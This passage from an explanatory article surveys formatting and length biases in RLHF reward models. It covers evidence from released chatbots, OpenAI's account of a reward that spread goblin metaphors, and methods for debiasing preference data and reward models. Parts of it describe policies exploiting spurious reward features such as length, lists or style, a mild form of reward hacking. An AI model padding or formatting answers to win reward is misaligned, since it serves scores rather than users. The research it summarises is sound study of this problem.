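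Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty discouraged the model from repeating itself to reach the target length and pushed it to write more descriptively. The results support this: when they removed the penalty, the length-only model's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. A model rewarded for a crude feature can therefore improve in other ways, so a rise in length or formatting doesn't prove that the answers got worse.

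A stronger penalty didn't reliably prevent answers from getting longer. Tripling it cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120, but the average Stack answer fell only from 257 to 250, and the average RLCD answer rose slightly, to 97. On all three datasets, the simulated judges preferred the model trained with the ordinary penalty.

### Formatting habits in released models

Commercial models differ enough in layout that a classifier can often tell them apart from layout alone. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They replaced the text with a filler marker, leaving only bold and italic type, headers, numbered lists, bullet points and code blocks. A classifier trained on most of these answers identified the source of the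 rest 73.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

Sun, Yin and colleagues identified which model wrote a text with 97.1% accuracy from the full text and 95.1% after removing markdown and punctuation. Word choice is therefore an even stronger clue to a model's identity than layout. Claude often used no bold text or headers, while ChatGPT tended to add headers and bold the key point of each list item. These models date from 2024, and their successors may format differently.

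A second comparison seems to link these habits to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. The layout-only classifier was right 77.7% of the time among four small open chat models and 38.5% of the time among their base versions, which had learned only to continue text. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. But the chat models were answering users' requests and the base models were continuing web pages, so some of the difference comes from the task. Chat training also usually includes both example answers and preference data, and this comparison can't separate their effects.

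A model can pick up a style from example answers alone. Sun, Yin and colleagues trained two copies of the base model Qwen2.5-7B, one on answers by Llama and the other on answers by Gemma, with no preference training. A classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. When they instead trained base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues, the accuracy of telling those two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above chance. These tests used the full text, so they don't isolate how well layout carries over, but they show that a chatbot could get its bullet points by imitating another chatbot, even if its own reward model neither rewards nor penalizes them.

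Comparing one model before and after preference training gives better evidence of cause. The two Tülu 3 answers that Lambert prints, prose before DPO and lists after it, allow this comparison for a single prompt. He also describes Starling Beta, a 2024 model whose developers applied a reward model and PPO to another team's finished chat model, OpenChat. Its answers became longer on average, and it moved up ten places on Arena. Training on example answers can't easily explain the added length, since Lambert describes the training as entirely reward modelling and PPO. He thinks the extra length helped the raters in this case.

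Developers can also ignore such scores. According to Lambert, the Olmo 3 team chose a final version that did better in maths, coding and reasoning over versions that LLM judges scored higher on chat. So even among models with similar preference training, the amount of formatting may depend on which version the developer chose to release.

### How ChatGPT came to mention goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of using goblins and gremlins in metaphors to a particular reward, though this habit is one of word choice rather than format. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%, and that of "gremlin" by 52%.

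The creature words were concentrated in answers for users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. That setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so Nerdy answers mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often as other answers did. The setting instructed the model to use playful language, which could explain some of this. OpenAI then compared answers to the same reinforcement learning tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than those without.

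OpenAI applied this reward only to training samples with the Nerdy instructions, but the words increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without them. OpenAI also used some of the models' answers in later supervised training, so newer models could learn to overuse the words from older ones. GPT-5.5 never launched with a Nerdy setting, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI found many examples containing them in its supervised training data. The models had also come to overuse mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

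By then OpenAI had retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. The company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of goblins.

This is stronger evidence than a count of goblin mentions, because it connects the habit to a measured difference in reward. But OpenAI doesn't report training a model without the Nerdy reward for comparison, so this isn't a controlled experiment. The 76.2% figure also gives only the direction of the preference, not its size.

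Lists could plausibly spread in the same way. The Skywork reward model that Wang and colleagues tested gave lists a large bonus in how-to guides and almost none on varied prompts. A policy trained on that reward might learn to write lists in guides, where they often help, and then also use them in other answers, where the reward barely favors them. Nobody seems to have tested this. Developers have also published much less about where their models' emojis, dashes and bullet points come from than OpenAI has about its goblins.

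### Format by instruction

Some formatting is a deliberate product decision. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company's models should behave. Its first version, from May 2024, made markdown and a chatty style the default in interactive use and called for minimal formatting otherwise. A later version had a section on appropriate style. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes that section as default guidance on formatting and delivery, and gives "neat bullet points" as one example. A list in a ChatGPT answer may therefore come from a rule OpenAI chose rather than from a bias in its preference data.

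System prompts can also hide formatting habits that a model learned in training. Anthropic's system prompts restrict emojis and lists, so Claude's answers in the Claude app may contain fewer of them than the same model would write without the prompt. To measure the effect of training, researchers need to test a model with no system prompt, or with the same one before and after training.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI retired most of the detailed style guidance in its Model Spec. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that style is now supposed to adapt to people's preferences. A new section explains how a model should infer those preferences from conversations, memories and other context. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives a general reason for the revision: as models become more capable, they need good judgement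 in situations their instructions don't address.

Adapting to each reader could help people whose tastes differ from the average, such as the annotators who preferred paragraphs when most chose bullets. It could also give the reward more influence over format. Developers can check a model's answers against a written default, but a model told to follow people's preferences may fall back on whatever its training rewarded when it knows little about the user. Which effect is larger will depend on how OpenAI trains for the new Spec. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

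The retired guidance also covered more than layout. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that OpenAI cut back principles such as "love humanity" and "be curious" as matters of style, though he considers them much more than stylistic preferences.

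## Can the bias be removed from the preference data?

A dataset owner can try to weaken a format bias before training by deleting pairs, collecting different labels, adding new pairs or changing how much each pair counts. Deleting pairs weakens the bias but lowers accuracy. Adding pairs lowers accuracy less, but pairs that penalise a feature can make a reward model score it lower than readers would. Nobody has yet shown that asking labellers different questions helps.

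### Deleting formatted pairs

Zhang and colleagues deleted every UltraFeedback pair in which either answer contained bold text or a list, which removed 57% of their data. They trained one reward model on the full set and another on the rest, then compared them on paired edits and on RewardBench, a set of test pairs in which the better answer is known. All figures are percentages.

| Training data | Prefers bold | Prefers lists | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
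|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 89.0 | 92.5 | 98.3 | 71.4 | 83.1 | 85.1 |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0 | 52.5 | 92.2 | 64.4 | 75.5 | 81.4 |

No bias was detectable in 200 paired edits, but accuracy fell in all four RewardBench categories. Zhang and colleagues had already removed test pairs in which only one answer had bold text or a list, so the loss of formatting as a shortcut doesn't fully explain the drop.

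They attribute the loss to the smaller dataset. That is likely, but they didn't train a model on a random 43% of the pairs for comparison, so the loss could also come from which pairs they deleted. For example, answers with lists may include many of the longer explanations.

A narrower filter might delete fewer pairs by keeping those in which both answers have lists, since a reward model learns little about lists from them. If formatting appeared independently in the two answers, keeping such pairs would reduce the deleted share from 57% to about 45%. The reduction would be larger if some questions tend to lead to formatting in both answers.

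### Asking raters a different question

UltraFeedback chooses the preferred answer by averaging four separate scores from GPT-4. Its format preferences are weaker than those in datasets with a single overall judgement, and some are reversed. For example, exclamation marks appear in 22.5% of preferred answers and 24.0% of rejected ones in UltraFeedback, compared with 23.3% of preferred answers and 21.8% of rejected ones in AlpacaEval.

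Zhang and colleagues say only that the separate scores may explain this, because the datasets also differ in other ways. An experiment could test this explanation by having some raters give one overall judgement and others give separate scores for the same pairs.

Even if separate scores reduce the skew, they may not reduce it enough. The reward model that favored lists in 92.5% of paired edits learned to do so from UltraFeedback's labels.

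### Adding the feature to rejected answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs that contradict the bias, a method called counterfactual data augmentation. They began with Skywork pairs in which neither answer had a list. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer to make it more structured, and the original chosen answer remained the preferred one. They mixed 750 such pairs with 250 ordinary examples from Arena to keep the data from becoming too unusual, then trained finished reward models further on the mixture. They treated the other four features similarly.

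Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the results varied by feature. The table gives changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Skew rate | Miscalibration rate | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
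| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Nearly all of the improvement was on vagueness and jargon. For structure, miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, which Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute to overcorrection. The reward models had already picked the structured version about as often as readers did, so training them to pick it less often moved them further from readers' choices. They still picked it in roughly 80% of pairs after the training.

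The rise for structure could be due to chance, since its interval includes zero. However, the intervals treat the verdicts before and after training as independent samples. If both sets of verdicts cover the same 100 pairs, the true uncertainty is probably smaller.

Whether this was an overcorrection also depends on what readers prefer. Soumik's annotators chose markdown only 57% of the time, so by their standard a ten-point fall would be an improvement.

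General accuracy, measured by average RewardBench score, stayed about the same after training on one feature and fell by about 0.9% after joint training on length, jargon and vagueness. The method assumes that the originally preferred answer is still better after the rewrite. If a list makes the rejected answer much easier to use, the new label may be wrong.

### The same method for biases found automatically

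He and colleagues used this approach on the six biases that RewardExplainer had found, such as those toward padding and assertive phrasing. GPT-4o added one of these features to a rejected answer, and a filter kept the new pair only if the chosen answer was still clearly better. As a control, they trained the same reward models on an equal number of ordinary preference pairs.

The table shows scores on RewardHackBench, which tests whether a reward model resists answers designed to exploit it, and on its style category.

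| Reward model | Test | Before | Ordinary pairs | Debiasing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | overall | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX | style | 74.6 | 79.8 | 78.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | overall | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | style | 72.0 | 75.7 | 75.1 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3-1.7B | overall | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3-1.7B | style | 80.3 | 79.8 | 79.8 |

The ordinary pairs alone produced 60% to 70% of the overall gain. On style, they did as well as the debiasing pairs or slightly better, which isn't surprising, because none of the six biases is a format feature. On JudgeBiasBench, the debiasing pairs beat the ordinary pairs by 5.3 points for FsfairX and 4.4 for RM-Mistral-7B, but by only 0.3 for the Skywork model. He and colleagues had found the six biases in RM-Mistral-7B, so the newer Skywork model may not have shared them.

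### Borrowing answers from other questions

An owner can also reduce a bias without identifying it. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) reason that an answer's quality depends on the question, while a liking for bold type or length does not. They therefore also train their robust reward model (RRM) on answers written for other questions.

They match each preference pair with two others drawn at random. Each question then has six answers, two of its own and four that belong to other questions. Six answers form 15 pairs, one of which is the original, and simple rules label the other 14:

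- In eight pairs, one answer belongs to the question, and that answer wins.
- In six pairs, neither answer belongs to the question, and the pair is a tie.

For the basil question, a plain answer about basil beats a guide to changing a tyre, however many headings the guide has. A tyre guide in bullets and a tax guide in prose tie because neither answers the question.

Many of the new pairs are too easy to be useful for training. The researchers ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of them and kept those on which its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This enlarged the training set from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. About 1.7 million of the 4.9 million pairs they checked must have passed the filter, so the ordinary model often made errors this large even on answers to the wrong question.

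Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose 14 points on Chat-Hard and five on Safety, but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on Reasoning. A policy trained with the new reward model wrote shorter answers, averaging 1,723 characters instead of 2,416. Its length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, but its ordinary win rate rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) also found the approach effective.

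The ties contributed little. Without them, the length-controlled win rate was 51.7%, and the MT-Bench score was slightly higher. The other new pairs may reduce the bias by themselves. Before filtering, their winners and losers come from the same pool of answers, so formatting is equally common in both. Adding them to the original pairs, where formatting is more common among the winners, makes the overall difference smaller.

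RRM is less suited to correcting a preference that depends on the question, such as the Skywork model's tendency to score how-to guides higher when they use lists. Training a reward model to score a relevant paragraph above an irrelevant list may not change how it compares two relevant guides.

### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose a more direct way to teach a model to be indifferent to style, without changing the loss function. They add tie pairs, in which two equally good answers differ in style. For each pair, they either choose the preferred answer at random or include the pair twice, with each answer marked as preferred once.

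Suppose a reward model scores the formatted basil answer half a point above the prose version, which implies a 62% chance that the formatted answer is preferred. Each label favouring the formatted answer then pushes this lead up with a strength of 0.38, while each label favouring prose pushes it down with a strength of 0.62. If the labels are balanced, the lead shrinks until it reaches zero, where the pushes cancel out on average.

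In the earlier example with two features, quality had a weight of 0.333 and format 0.133, in units of $2/\beta$. Now add one tie for every ordinary pair. Each tie has no difference in quality, and its difference in format has a second moment of 1. The ties add nothing to the chosen answers' total lead on either feature, because their labels are balanced, but they double the total second moment for format:

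$$w^\star = \frac{2}{\beta}
\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 2 \end{pmatrix}^{-1}
\begin{pmatrix} 0.4 \\ 0.3 \end{pmatrix}
\approx \frac{2}{\beta}
\begin{pmatrix} 0.371 \\ 0.057 \end{pmatrix}$$

(Averaging over twice as many pairs halves both the matrix and the vector, so the answer is the same.) The format weight falls by more than half, and the quality weight rises because it now accounts for wins that format partly accounted for before.

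The same formula can compare ties with counterfactual pairs. Suppose the rejected answer in each counterfactual pair has one more unit of formatting than the chosen answer, and chosen answers have their usual lead in quality.

| Pairs added per 100 ordinary pairs | Format weight with ties | Format weight with counterfactual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 10 | 0.118 | 0.018 |
| 25 | 0.100 | −0.098 |
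| 100 | 0.057 | −0.371 |

About 12 counterfactual pairs per 100 ordinary ones reduce the reward model's format weight to zero, and any more make the model penalize formatting. Ties reduce the weight much more slowly but can't push it below zero. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* makes the same point in general terms and adds that counterfactual pairs work only for features that someone can name and measure.

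In the hotel experiment, adding 30% ties with large differences in the irrelevant attributes raised accuracy from 64% to 87% on cases where the correlation was reversed. Ties with small differences raised it to 77%. Accuracy on cases like the training data stayed at 91% to 92%.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that adding tied pairs to the training data for ordinary DPO worsened performance on translation and summarisation. Two variants of DPO that give ties their own probability avoided this decline.

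### Who decides what is a tie?

Developers often discard pairs that would suit tie training. The dataset of 700,000 pairs used for RRM, for example, excludes pairs with similar scores on the grounds that their labels are more likely to be wrong. Tie training could use these pairs because it doesn't depend on which answer is slightly better.

But annotators who like formatting may call a pair a tie when one answer is better in quality. In the two-feature example, format has 40% as much weight as quality. Suppose annotators make the same trade-off and call it a tie when one answer has an extra unit of formatting but is 0.4 units worse in quality. The reward model already gives those two answers equal scores, so training on such ties doesn't change it, however many there are.

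A commenter on the tie-training post raised a similar problem, that developers can't observe true quality. The reply was that tie training can't go beyond the best judgement available, but that careful judgements of ties can still reduce a bias learned from hasty ones.

Editing one answer into two layouts avoids much of this problem because the content stays nearly the same, but the two versions may not be equally useful. A cook probably has good reason to prefer numbered steps to a paragraph, and balanced labels would train away that preference.

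### Choosing the most useful ties

If the reward model already gives two tied answers the same score, training on them has no effect. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues therefore choose ties from a larger pool. The thorough version of their method estimates how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features, which requires gradients and an estimate of the loss function's curvature. The other version needs less computation. It trains a model on the ordinary pairs first, then keeps the ties whose answers that model scores most differently.

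For a tie with a score difference of $m$, the expected benefit under their assumptions is proportional to

$$m \tanh\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)$$

A tie with a two-point difference should help about 12 times as much as one with a half-point difference.

They tested this on the hotel task and on an emoji task, which used pairs of a safe and an unsafe answer, with the safe one always preferred. They inserted emojis so that safe answers usually had more than unsafe ones in training and fewer in the test. Each tie paired a safe answer with a copy that had no emojis. The table gives accuracy with the correlations reversed, after training Llama-3.2-1B with 500 ties.

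| Task | Ties chosen at random | Ties with the largest score differences |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

The less thorough rule also did better on emojis. But random choice would give 50% accuracy, so the emoji-trained model still made many mistakes.

These ties came from exact edits to controlled data. When annotators declare the ties, a large score difference may instead mean that one answer is better and the annotators missed it, so the rule could select their mistakes. Someone would need to check the selected pairs before training on them.

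### Reversing the labels

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, look for ties already in the training data, meaning pairs whose two answers agree on the facts. They were teaching a language model new facts, using a reference answer as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. About two thirds of the pairs were ties, so ordinary DPO was penalising correct answers for their style.

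An LLM judge identifies these pairs, and the method reverses their labels. If $p$ is the share of pairs with a real factual difference, each reversed pair gets a weight of

$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

With two factual pairs and three reversed pairs that differ only in style, each reversed pair counts as two thirds of a pair. The reversed pairs' total push away from the reference style is then 3 × 2/3 = 2, which equals the factual pairs' push towards it.

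Random labels counteract a style preference only once it has begun to form, so they don't cancel the first push towards that style. Deleting the style-only pairs doesn't cancel that push either, because the remaining pairs also differ in style.

However, the cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and only if the difference in style is about the same in every pair. That is plausible when all the chosen answers follow one template and one model writes all the rejected ones, but much less so in ordinary chat data, where either answer may have the list. On a reading-comprehension test, the reversed labels improved the model's accuracy and standard DPO did not, but that result concerns factual recall, not a preference for formatting.

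### Reweighting the existing pairs

*Patterning in Practice* describes a way to reduce a bias without writing or collecting any pairs. The researchers trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B on Skywork data, then estimated how giving each training pair slightly more weight would change the model's loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard parts of RM-Bench. They call this effect a susceptibility. For part $i$ of the benchmark and training pair $j$, it is

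$$\chi_{ij} = -\operatorname{Cov}\bigl[\phi_i,\; \ell_j - L\bigr]$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the loss on that part of the benchmark, $\ell_j$ is the loss on the training pair, and $L$ is the average training loss. The covariance is over many slightly different versions of the trained network. If versions that fit pair $j$ unusually well also do well on the Hard questions, giving the pair more weight should improve the Hard score.

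The researchers' first target was a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on Hard. They calculated the weights that should produce it and retrained the model. Their second target treated five kinds of question separately, so it had 15 parts instead of three. The last two columns use the earlier formulas for the leads that correctness and style add to an answer's score.

| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 | Lead for correctness | Lead for style |
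|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Three-part target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 76.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Fifteen-part target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 73.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The three-part target removed about two thirds of the lead for style, but unlike the newer Skywork models, the model became no better at recognising correct answers. Both the target and the main result came from RM-Bench, so the losses on RewardBench 2 are a more independent sign of the target's drawbacks.

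The three-part target also made accuracy collapse on harmless questions that the model might wrongly refuse. The researchers traced most of the collapse to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the cause with an ablation. Filtering and random ties offer no comparable way to trace a fault to particular pairs. The weights also transferred to the 2B and 27B versions of Gemma 2 without recalculation, and partly to Llama 3.1 8B, so one could calculate them on a small model and use them for a larger one.

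### Known and unknown biases

An owner who knows the bias should first find out how much readers like the feature. If they don't care about it, edited ties are the safer choice because they can't teach the reward model to penalize it. If readers like the feature but the reward model favors it more than they do, a small number of counterfactual pairs works better, since the owner can add them gradually and stop when the two skew rates match. The owner should leave out questions on which the feature clearly helps, such as requests for recipes when the feature is numbered lists. Reweighting is an option if a benchmark for the bias already exists and the owner can train twice.

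Someone who doesn't know which biases the data contains can start with RRM, which needs no list of suspected biases and no new annotations, but much more training. The other option is to train on varied ties. The tie-training post suggests telling a language model to change an answer in many ways without changing its quality, then having people or models check the result. These ties can reduce a bias nobody has noticed, but only if it involves a feature that the model happens to vary. For example, if the model leaves every bulleted list in place, the ties won't reduce a preference for lists.

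## Can the bias be removed from the reward model itself?

A developer can also correct the reward model instead of the preference data. One reward model, trained with separate outputs for quality and format, lost nearly all of its preference for bold text and lists while staying about as accurate. Correcting a finished reward model requires far fewer resources, but most such corrections deal with length. The few that deal with formatting either remove only part of the preference or have been tested only in ways that can't detect overcorrection.

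### Separate outputs for quality and length

An ordinary reward model ends in a linear layer that turns the network's internal summary of an answer into one number. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives this layer two outputs, called heads, one for quality and one for length. The reward model learns from the sum of the two. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on the quality head.

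Write $r_Q$ for the quality head and $r_F$ for the head that should absorb the unwanted feature. The ranking loss for a preference pair is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, applied to the sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = -\log \sigma\Bigl(\bigl[r_Q(x, y^{+}) + r_F(x, y^{+})\bigr] - \bigl[r_Q(x, y^{-}) + r_F(x, y^{-})\bigr]\Bigr)$$

This loss depends only on the total, so it gives the network no reason to put length in one head and quality in the other. A correlation loss does that:

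$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}} = \bigl|\rho(r_Q, f)\bigr| - \rho(r_F, f)$$

Here $f$ measures the unwanted feature, such as the number of tokens, and $\rho$ is the correlation across the answers in a training batch. The correlation loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality head is uncorrelated with length and the length head is perfectly correlated with it. If labellers often picked the longer answer, the length head can account for those choices, so the quality head doesn't have to. Training minimises the ranking loss plus $\lambda$ times the correlation loss, which is computed separately for chosen and rejected answers. ODIN also has a term that keeps the weights of the two heads at right angles.

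On conversations from the OpenAssistant dataset, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01. Accuracy on held-out pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%, even though the longer answer was preferred in 66% of those pairs.

The correlation overstates how complete the correction is. The corrected reward model was right on 82.4% of the pairs in which labellers preferred the longer answer and on 45.4% of the other pairs. It must therefore have picked the longer answer about 73% of the time, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model and 66% for the labellers.

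A reward can be uncorrelated with length overall and still favour the longer of two answers to the same question, because the correlation pools answers to different questions. The ranking loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it. The network could therefore lower all its scores on questions that attract long answers, which would bring the overall correlation to zero without changing how any two answers to the same question compare. The paper doesn't test whether this happened.

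Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B with two reinforcement-learning algorithms under many settings, then compared the best GPT-4 score each method reached at each average length. For answers of 210 tokens or more, policies trained with ODIN scored higher than those trained with an ordinary reward model, even one with a length penalty. Eight college students also preferred the ODIN policies' answers when comparing answers of similar length.

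### Separate outputs for quality and format

Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to formatting by letting $f$ count bold words or list items. Bold text caused a problem because it appeared in fewer than 2% of the answers in their data. If the rate is 1%, 28% of batches of 128 answers contain no bold text, so the counts are all zero and the correlation is undefined. Another 36% of batches contain exactly one answer with bold text. The correlation then depends entirely on how that answer scored, and the loss pushes its quality score towards the average, however good or bad the answer is.

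Zhang and colleagues therefore put training pairs with the feature into the same batches and skipped the correlation loss in batches without the feature. The table shows the results, in per cent, on their paired edits and on RewardBench.

| Correction | Prefers bold | Prefers lists | Reasoning | Safety | Chat | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 92.5 | 85.1 | 83.1 | 98.3 | 71.4 |
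| Bold, ordinary batches | 56.0 | – | 81.0 | 75.8 | 84.2 | 63.3 |
| Bold, regrouped | 54.5 | – | 88.6 | 83.3 | 98.0 | 72.5 |
| Lists, ordinary batches | – | 57.0 | 88.9 | 82.9 | 98.4 | 71.6 |
| Lists, regrouped | – | 54.0 | 89.4 | 83.6 | 98.4 | 72.9 |
| Both, regrouped | 50.5 | 53.0 | 89.7 | 82.9 | 97.2 | 72.8 |

(The correlation loss has a weight of 0.2 in the last row and 0.1 in the others.)

Regrouping restored the lost accuracy but hardly changed the remaining preference for bold. Lists, which were about 20 times as common as bold text, did not need regrouping at this weight. At a weight of 0.2, ordinary batches lowered accuracy for lists too, to 92.7% on Chat. By contrast, deleting the formatted pairs had lowered accuracy in every category.

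These results also show that the network didn't just shift its scores between questions, because a paired edit compares two versions of an answer to the same question. However, the method is meant to make the network indifferent to lists, so it also removes any preference for them that readers share.

The paper says that "only" $r^D$ serves as the reward in this evaluation. This is almost certainly a slip for $r^A$, because the paper defines $r^D$ as the format head and $r^A$ as the quality head. The format head is trained to follow the number of bold words, so testing it should have shown a much stronger preference for bold text than 54.5%. ODIN, on which the method is based, also keeps the quality head.

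Zhang and colleagues used the debiased reward model to rank eight chat models on AlpacaEval prompts.

| Model | Rank, ordinary reward model | Rank, debiased reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1 | 2 |
| OpenPipe MoA (GPT-4 Turbo) | 7 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 3 8B, WPO version | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (1106 preview) | 8 | 7 |
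| Llama 3 8B | 6 | 8 |

With the debiased reward, every Llama model fell and every other model rose. The new ranking is more believable, since the ordinary reward model had put a plain 8-billion-parameter Llama above GPT-4 Turbo. But a fine-tuned version of that Llama still ranks above GPT-4 Turbo. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their reward model, which is built on Llama, favours answers by Llama models, a bias that removing two format features wouldn't fix. They didn't train a policy with the debiased reward.

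### Subtracting a fitted length effect

A developer using someone else's reward model may be unable to retrain it. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct only its scores. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bonus that depends on length alone:

$$r(x, y) = r^{*}(x, y) + b(|y|)$$

To estimate the bonus, they collect many scored answers and fit a smooth curve $\hat r$ of reward against length. At each length, the fit gives more weight to answers of similar length and less to outliers. The corrected lead of one answer over another is

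$$r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2) - \bigl[\hat r(|y_1|) - \hat r(|y_2|)\bigr]$$

Suppose answers of about 500 characters score 1.0 on average and those of about 1,500 characters score 1.6. The correction removes this 0.6-point difference, so a long answer that led a short one by 0.5 points now trails it by 0.1.

The method needs no preference labels, and correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor. Across 33 reward models, it raised the average RewardBench score by 3.11 points, with the largest gains for the most biased models. In four combinations of policy and reward model, DPO on the corrected scores gave a higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval. Huang and colleagues report that the method also extends to markdown features.

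The weak point is the assumption that longer answers are no better than short ones on average. If longer answers win partly because they include more of what the user asked for, the curve treats that as bias too. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025) makes this objection to earlier length corrections generally and proposes adjusting how much length counts for each question.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested the fitted correction on RM-Bench, and their results show some overcorrection. FsfairX's accuracy fell from 88.4% to 59.6% on Easy and rose from 49.8% to 80.1% on Hard. An elaborate style gave an answer a lead of 1.0 points before the correction and a deficit of 0.5 after it, according to the earlier formulas. On a second reward model, GRM, the same method reduced the lead from 1.0 to about 0.1,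 which is close to ideal. One possible reason for the difference is that the curve pools answers to many questions, so it also picks up differences between topics.

### A length penalty inside DPO

DPO has no separate reward model whose scores a developer could adjust. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore put the correction into the loss. They start from the usual training objective and subtract $\alpha$ points of reward for every token, which changes the best possible policy to

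$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y) - \alpha |y|)/\beta}$$

Solving for $r$ gives the ordinary DPO score $s_\theta$ plus $\alpha|y|$ and a term that cancels within a pair. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\Bigl(s_\theta(x_i, y_i^{+}) - s_\theta(x_i, y_i^{-}) + \alpha\bigl(|y_i^{+}| - |y_i^{-}|\bigr)\Bigr)$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.01, a chosen answer that is 50 tokens longer than its rival starts with a lead of 0.5, which attributes part of its win to length. The first training step then gives this pair a weight of 0.38 instead of the usual 0.5. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.62. Park and colleagues describe the term as a separate learning rate for each pair.

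A 2.8-billion-parameter model was trained on dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. In the dialogue data, chosen answers averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76, but ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. With the length penalty, answers stayed about as long as the starting model's.

At the same drift penalty $\beta$, the length penalty made no statistically significant difference to win rates judged by GPT-4. But when ordinary DPO used a $\beta$ large enough to give answers of the same length, the length-penalised model's win rate was higher by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. A large $\beta$ discourages every change to the policy, including useful ones, while the length penalty discourages only added length.

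*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead changes how DPO computes the likelihood of an answer, and reports better performance with answers 10–40% shorter. Park and colleagues tested only a length penalty, but they note that their derivation holds for any penalty, so a count of headings or bold phrases could replace the token count.

### Removing a direction from the activations

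The reward model represents an answer as a high-dimensional vector $h$, and the linear layer computes the reward as $w^\top h + b$. If longer answers differ from shorter ones mainly along one direction, a developer can remove that direction from $h$.

Fein and colleagues find it with a difference-of-means probe. They take the verbose and concise correct solutions from their school maths experiment, average the vectors for each group, and subtract:

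$$p = \frac{\bar h_{\text{verbose}} - \bar h_{\text{concise}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{verbose}} - \bar h_{\text{concise}} \rVert}, \qquad h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

The first formula gives a unit vector $p$, and the second removes the part of $h$ along it. Because the reward is linear in $h$, this is the same as replacing the final layer's weights $w$ with $w - (w^\top p)\,p$.

How well this works depends on whether $p$ contains only length. Suppose the score is 2 × quality + 0.5 × length. If $p$ is pure length, removing it leaves 2 × quality. But if the verbose examples were also better written, $p$ might be 0.6 × quality + 0.8 × length. The corrected score would then be 1.04 × quality − 0.78 × length, so the reward model would lose almost half its sensitivity to quality and start penalising length.

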